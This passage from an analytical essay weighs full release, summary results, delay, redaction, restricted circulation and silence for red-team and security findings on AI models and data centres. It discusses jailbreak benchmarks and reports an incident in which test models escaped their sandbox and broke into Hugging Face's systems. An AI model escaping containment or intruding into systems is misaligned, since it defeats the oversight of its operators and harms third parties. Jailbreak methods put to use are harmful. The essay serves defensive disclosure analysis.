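A published warning could bring about all of the $2 billion in extra security spending that the American Security Project wants without visibly changing the totals. The organisation says that more than $500 billion has already gone into new AI data centres. If about 5 percent of that went to security, the share that the Security Industry Association gives for data centre construction, security spending came to roughly $25 billion. An extra $2 billion would add 8 percent, which is less than the uncertainty in that estimate.

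Attention to physical security has clearly risen. In industry surveys cited by the American Security Project, the share of professionals who name it as a leading threat to American data centres rose from 40 percent in 2024 to 61 percent. Researchers published a great deal on the subject in those years, but people also attacked data centres. Iran's strikes in March 2026 are likely to affect operators' budgets as the Metcalf attack affected utilities', and operators would have heard about the strikes without any think tank's report.

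Pressure from customers and regulators could also explain spending on defence. Cloud providers that host federal systems must meet federal requirements for physical security, regardless of what anyone has published. The American Security Project thinks that better security could become a selling point for American data centres abroad. Insurers might also press for better security.

Attacks, customers and published warnings should each affect defence spending differently. If attacks are the main cause, spending should rise most at sites within the attackers' reach, such as those in the Gulf. If customers are, it should rise first in buildings that host government or financial work. If published warnings are, owners should fix the weaknesses described in print sooner than similar unpublished ones. Operators already hold the records needed to check for this last effect. An author could make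 that easier by writing down before publication which purchases or design changes the warning ought to cause, and asking owners about them a year later.

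## Ways of releasing, redacting and withholding red-team findings

An author who hopes that a warning will change spending doesn't have to publish everything behind it. Between releasing the whole work and saying nothing, an author can publish only summary results, give owners time to make repairs first, redact the dangerous passages, or show the work to a few chosen readers. An author who holds something back is trying to lower u in the earlier inequality, the chance that publication gives an attacker usable knowledge, without much lowering f₁, the chance of a timely fix.

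### Full release

Readers of a full release can repeat the work, check it and build on it. JailbreakBench is a public test of how well AI models withstand jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) note in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that JailbreakBench's creators require contributors to release their submissions openly.

A full release gives attackers all the material, so they don't have to infer any of it. It can also make the prompts less useful for testing, because developers can train models on them, which raises the models' scores without making them more resistant to new attacks. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks have almost no useful life.

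Full release makes most sense when nothing in use depends on the weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described better attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affects any system in production, so publication gave attackers nothing they could break into, and the signature scheme's designers learned of a serious weakness before people relied on it. The result on simplified AES could still help someone attack full AES later, so an author following Shevlane and Dafoe's advice would consider that risk too.

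### Summary results

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, was more cautious with the jailbreak benchmark it released in October 2026. It tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 hazardous requests, first in plain form and then reworked with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent. The table shows how MLCommons divided its material.

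| Material | Public | Withheld, with controlled access for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each system's overall grade and its loss of safety under attack; results by hazard and by class of attack, pooled across systems | Each system's results for a particular hazard or class of attack |
| Attacks | Broad classes | The choice of attacks, the prompts and the code |
| Scoring | Rules, stages and measured error rates | The judging models, their prompts and their decision thresholds |

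Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically do. They also asked whether attackers lack information or materials, since a published result matters more when information is the obstacle. They expect never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results on indiscriminate weapons. They plan to publish more on child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts told them that results for each system would help the organisations that respond to this abuse.

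Attackers can still learn which broad classes of jailbreak worked best. They may also be able to recover some withheld results by subtraction. Suppose eight systems give unsafe answers on one hazard an average of 20 percent of the time. If MLCommons later runs the same tests on those eight systems and a ninth, and reports an average of 22 percent, the ninth system's rate must be 9 × 22 − 8 × 20, or 38 percent. MLCommons plans to change its selection of systems and widen its range of attacks in the next version, which would make such subtraction unreliable.

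Withholding probably does little to stop skilled attackers here. Anyone can download the eight models, and MLCommons took its jailbreaks from existing work, so a competent team could run similar tests itself. The restrictions mainly hinder less skilled readers and stop developers from training on the test.

Outsiders can't see the prompts and answers, so they have to take much of the scoring on trust. The automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, and their error rate is still above MLCommons' target. Three of the larger models appeared safer under attack than without it, which could be real robustness or a measurement error. Outsiders can't tell which without the prompts and answers. MLCommons keeps full records for authorised auditors, but the only review that Maple and colleagues mention covered the attack code and was done by one of MLCommons' own member organisations.

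MLCommons withholds some results because of concerns about accuracy rather than danger. It won't publish each system's results by hazard until it can attach margins of error, and it used only 24 requests per hazard. If a model's true unsafe rate were 20 percent, 24 independent requests would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. Applying several jailbreaks to the same requests produces more answers but adds little independent evidence.

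### Delay and coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, readers eventually get the full finding, with a fix if there is one. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. Attackers should learn nothing in the meantime, but hints can leak. For example, a forum user posted about the PHP flaws a day before the patches came out.

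A long delay also gives other people time to find the flaw. Suppose four groups could find it, and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so in any month. The chance that none has found it is 54 percent after three months, 29 percent after six and 9 percent after a year. A 90-day delay may be a reasonable gamble for a software vendor, but an owner who needs five years to rebuild a site can't count on any secret lasting that long.

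Many flaws in AI models have no fix, so a vendor and a researcher have no obvious disclosure date to agree on. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such flaws may need longer delays and coordination among more parties. They also recommend treating an unfixable weakness as a class, and each specific attack that uses it as a separate flaw. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors that has no general remedy, is a precedent from ordinary computing. Companies patch the exploits they know of and add safeguards that make attacks harder. An author could divide an AI finding in the same way, describing the class openly and reporting each working method privately.

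Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models also has to contact each company. Some researchers therefore want new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate programmes that pay people for reporting them. Sinha and colleagues would rather extend the institutions that already handle software flaws, because attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in the model or in the ordinary software around it. That seems right for the software that serves models, where most reported flaws are ordinary bugs. Existing institutions have less experience with flaws in a model's behaviour, and these flaws may affect every developer at once. Whichever body collected the reports would hold many unfixed flaws, so it would itself be worth attacking.

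### Reporting an incident

After an incident, outsiders may already know part of what happened. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day, then gave updates on its blog and at a security conference. It published a full technical report on 26 August (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

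The report covers the sequence of events, the safeguards that failed, the lessons for security and for training models, and a plan to prevent a repeat. It also includes OpenAI's embarrassing admissions that early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that on-call staff who investigated an alert in June advised that the test did not need to stop. Other laboratories run similar tests, so they can compare their own precautions with the ones that failed. They would learn much less if OpenAI had said only that it had an incident and fixed it.

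OpenAI also published considerable technical detail about what the models did. Attackers can read it too, and OpenAI warns that they may adopt similar methods, which is a template hazard in Bostrom's sense. The delay in publishing reduced the risk somewhat, because OpenAI had told a software supplier about one of the flaws on 6 July, more than seven weeks before the report came out. But attackers can still use the general approach after a flaw is patched, and defenders could probably have learned most of the lessons from a less detailed account.

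A company that reports on its own incident also chooses what to emphasise. OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood Research are to publish their own report, which is a better check than a private review, although OpenAI selected both groups.

It would have been difficult for OpenAI to stay silent in this case, because Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side. An incident that stays inside one company creates no such pressure to disclose, so the published reports are probably a poor sample of all incidents.

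### Redaction

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), Gladstone AI's report on American AI data centres, is a good example of redaction because it kept the most striking claims but replaced sensitive passages with rows of asterisks. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes one attack whose details Harris and Harris removed. They say it could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. They also say the unredacted report circulated in the White House in the weeks before publication.

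According to a note on the first page, Harris and Harris randomised the length of the redacted text. This is a sensible precaution because, when the typeface is known, the width of a gap limits which words could fit it. If forty names are plausible and only five have the right width, the width rules out the other thirty-five. Random lengths remove that clue, but readers can still use the heading above a gap and the sentences around it to guess what kind of thing is missing.

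The most useful information for an attacker may be in the text that remains after redaction. A reader learns that a cheap attack with a very large effect exists, or at least that two people who spent a year investigating believe so. Suppose that searching for such an attack would cost a group $1 million, and that finding one would be worth $3 million to it. If the group thinks there is a 20 percent chance that one exists, the expected benefit is $600,000 and the search isn't worthwhile. If the published claim raises that chance to 80 percent, the expected benefit is $2.4 million and the search is worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but al-Zawahiri's message suggests that attackers respond to this kind of encouragement.

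Knowing the price and the effect also lets the group rule out any method that is expensive or causes only a short outage. A foreign intelligence service would gain less, since it has probably already looked for such methods.

Harris and Harris had a reason to publish those figures, because exact figures are more likely to alarm a politician or a company's board than a general statement about weak security. But they could have given the figures to the White House and told the public only that some cheap attacks could cause long outages. That would have weakened the headline and made searching for those attacks less attractive.

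Redaction also makes a claim hard to check or answer. Outsiders can't test the $20,000 estimate. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two weaknesses that could let attackers steal model weights, one of which had stayed unfixed for months after being reported internally. When Perrigo asked OpenAI for comment, a spokesperson said that it wasn't entirely clear what the claims referred to and that they appeared outdated. Readers can't tell from the redacted text whether this was a fair answer or an evasion. The White House doesn't own the data centres, so giving it the full text would help only if someone passed the details to the companies that do.

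RAND made almost the opposite choice in its studies of model weights in 2024 and of know-how in July 2026, which openly name classes of attack but present them in long lists with matching defences. In the 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort 44 routes into nine categories and conclude that the most important defence is compartmentalisation, which means limiting where a complete insight exists and who can see it. A company can compartmentalise without knowing which route is the most dangerous.

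A long list of attack routes poses less of an attention hazard than a single dramatic example. The 2024 study reduced that advantage by estimating how feasible each route was for different attackers, but companies need those estimates to decide which defences to buy first. RAND's summary of the 2026 study doesn't explain how the team handled sensitive detail, so it's unclear how much the level of generality is due to caution and how much to the framework's purpose.

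An editor can also remove an attack concept entirely. The futurist Marvin Cetron claims to have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001 in a 1994 government report. According to Boyd, he says the State Department deleted the prediction for fear of giving terrorists an idea they might not have had. If so, the deletion achieved little, because the idea was available to attackers anyway. After the attacks, people found more than a dozen earlier references to using hijacked aircraft as missiles, including a 1999 report that named al-Qaeda. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, nevertheless said she didn't think anybody could have predicted such an attack. Defenders had not acted on the idea, and it is hard to say whether one more warning in 1994 would have made a difference.

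### Restricted circulation

Authors can keep all the technical content if they show the full work only to the people who need it. The largest recent example concerns encryption, which data centres rely on like everyone else online. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing such work privately with the American government since the summer, and that it stayed secret for months.

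On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed the findings. The two companies said they had restricted access to the findings, had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

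Restricted circulation suits this case unusually well because the remedy already exists and owners can apply it without knowing what is wrong with the old system. The companies plan to move their systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended. A data centre owner who reads that somebody has found an unspecified cheap attack has no such remedy.

Attackers still know that the weaknesses exist, that they are in the underlying mathematics and that AI models helped to find them. They also know that the new standards are unaffected, which helps them narrow the candidates. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A foreign laboratory with a comparable model now has good reason to search for the same weaknesses.

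Delay also can't protect information that an adversary has already copied. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. New encryption will protect only what people send after they adopt it.

Rumours spread before the companies spoke. On 30 November, *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026) pointed out that a result can amaze cryptographers without letting anyone read real traffic. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that much of the early talk seems to have come from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and that some people wrongly said AI had "cracked" encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

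Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, blames the secrecy for much of this. The government won't say which encryption is affected, and the experts who could explain are keeping quiet. Soghoian calls panic an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade, and wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. The secrecy also makes the official advice hard to assess. The NSA's haste surprised Schneier because the replacement algorithms are all relatively new. Outside experts can't judge whether switching to them is worth the risk without knowing how serious the weaknesses in the old ones are.

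A government might go further and restrict the research itself. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputes such accounts.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that cryptography owes its strength to decades of open scrutiny, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. In her view, a pause would therefore deprive defenders of early warning without stopping adversaries. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument with approval, although they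 too have an interest in avoiding a pause.

The strength of the argument depends on how close the rivals are. If another country would find the same weaknesses within months, a pause gains almost nothing. If it is years behind and would find them sooner by stealing the work, a pause might give owners time to replace the old encryption. The independent discoveries by two American companies suggest that the first case is more likely, but both companies have leading models, so their discoveries are weaker evidence about laboratories elsewhere.

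Restricted circulation can also fail by keeping material from people who need it. A state homeland security official told Shapiro and Siegel that an overemphasis on secrecy kept useful information from state and local law enforcement. If governments have trouble getting warnings to their own police, they will probably find it harder to reach thousands of private data centre owners and their suppliers.

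### Silence

An organisation may also finish a red-team study and publish nothing. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, describes a two-day exercise that NIST ran with an AI safety company in October 2024. About 40 researchers tested several companies' systems and found 139 new ways to get round their safeguards. The organisers completed a report, but the government never released it.

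People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the aim was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden. NIST and its parent department declined to comment, so the explanation comes largely from anonymous sources. None of them cited danger to the public as the reason. In July 2025, the new administration's AI Action Plan called for the same kind of testing.

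Representatives of the companies attended the exercise and probably heard what the teams had found. Other developers did not receive the results, and neither did users of the NIST framework that the teams had applied. Participants reportedly found some of the framework's categories too vague to be useful. Press coverage later included a few examples of the methods, which attackers can read, but most developers still have no full report to work from.

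*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red-teaming is merely performative unless an organisation tracks the problems it finds, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new ones. A company can do all of this privately, and silence may be the best choice for a weakness that only it has. But customers and regulators then can't tell whether the company fixed the problems or ignored the report.

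Secrecy can also cause accidents. For decades, people digging in the wrong place had broken buried gas pipes, sometimes with fatal results, so American gas companies and officials publicised the pipes' locations as widely as they could. Boyd reports that after the attacks of 2001, many companies began taking the maps off their websites for fear of terrorists. Boyd doesn't say whether more accidents followed, but someone deciding whether to hide the maps should consider the risk of accidents as well as the risk of an attack. Shapiro and Siegel mention a law that requires plants to report the hazardous chemicals they store, partly so that neighbours know what is nearby. Fear of terrorism has greatly reduced public access to those reports.

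Officials seem to become more secretive over time, even without a decision about any particular document. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials from federal, state and local government and from industry. About 125 of them (67 percent) said that use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had increased since 2000, and only five said it had decreased. The government had more than a hundred categories of such labels. In March 2002 the White House chief of staff instructed agencies to withhold requested information whenever they had a legal basis to do so.

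The survey shows a change in practice but doesn't measure how much of the new secrecy was unjustified. Officials had more to protect after 2001, and many respondents were reached through the alumni network of one homeland security school. Still, the fear of blame that Shapiro and Siegel found among officials probably makes them too secretive, since people rarely notice when secrecy has prevented a defence.

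### Who decides

Authors usually make the first decision about what to withhold, as Harris and Harris did when they chose what to redact in their own report. Authors know the work best, but they also want readers, and they are subject to the unilateralist's curse. An employer may overrule an author, as appears to have happened with the NIST study, but employers will consider their own reputation as well as the public's safety. A journal can be more independent. The National Academy of Sciences' journal, for example, printed the milk paper over the government's objections. But many reports on AI infrastructure never go through a journal.

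Newspapers have also published stories that governments asked them to withhold. Soon after the Cold War, *The Washington Post* revealed that a West Virginia hotel sat above a secret bunker built to house Congress after a nuclear war. Boyd recounts that congressional leaders had asked the paper not to publish, but its executive editor judged that the story posed no grave danger. He was probably right, since lawmakers quickly acknowledged that the bunker was obsolete, but he made the decision without the information the government had.

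Governments can try to stop publication in court, but this can backfire, as it did with *Spycatcher*. In March 1979 an American judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing its article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The case made the article national news and gained it a far larger audience. The government also confirmed that the writer was on the right track by arguing that the article contained secret information. Other people then tried to work out the secret themselves. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by one of them, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November.

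A government that acts privately avoids that kind of publicity, but also avoids scrutiny. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He says it isn't entirely clear why the administration keeps this oversight hidden. He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, though he also praises it as proactive. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency restricted the right models, or whether it withheld some findings because they were useful for its own spying.

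Some cryptographers have set up a Cryptography Incident Review Group to examine results that AI systems discover. This resembles one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, letting someone other than the discoverer decide. Schneier infers from the group's membership that it expects results mainly on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. The group would need companies to show it their unpublished findings, and the government might object to that. A similar panel for findings about data centres would need engineers and owners as well as security researchers, to judge matters such as how long it takes to replace a cooling system.
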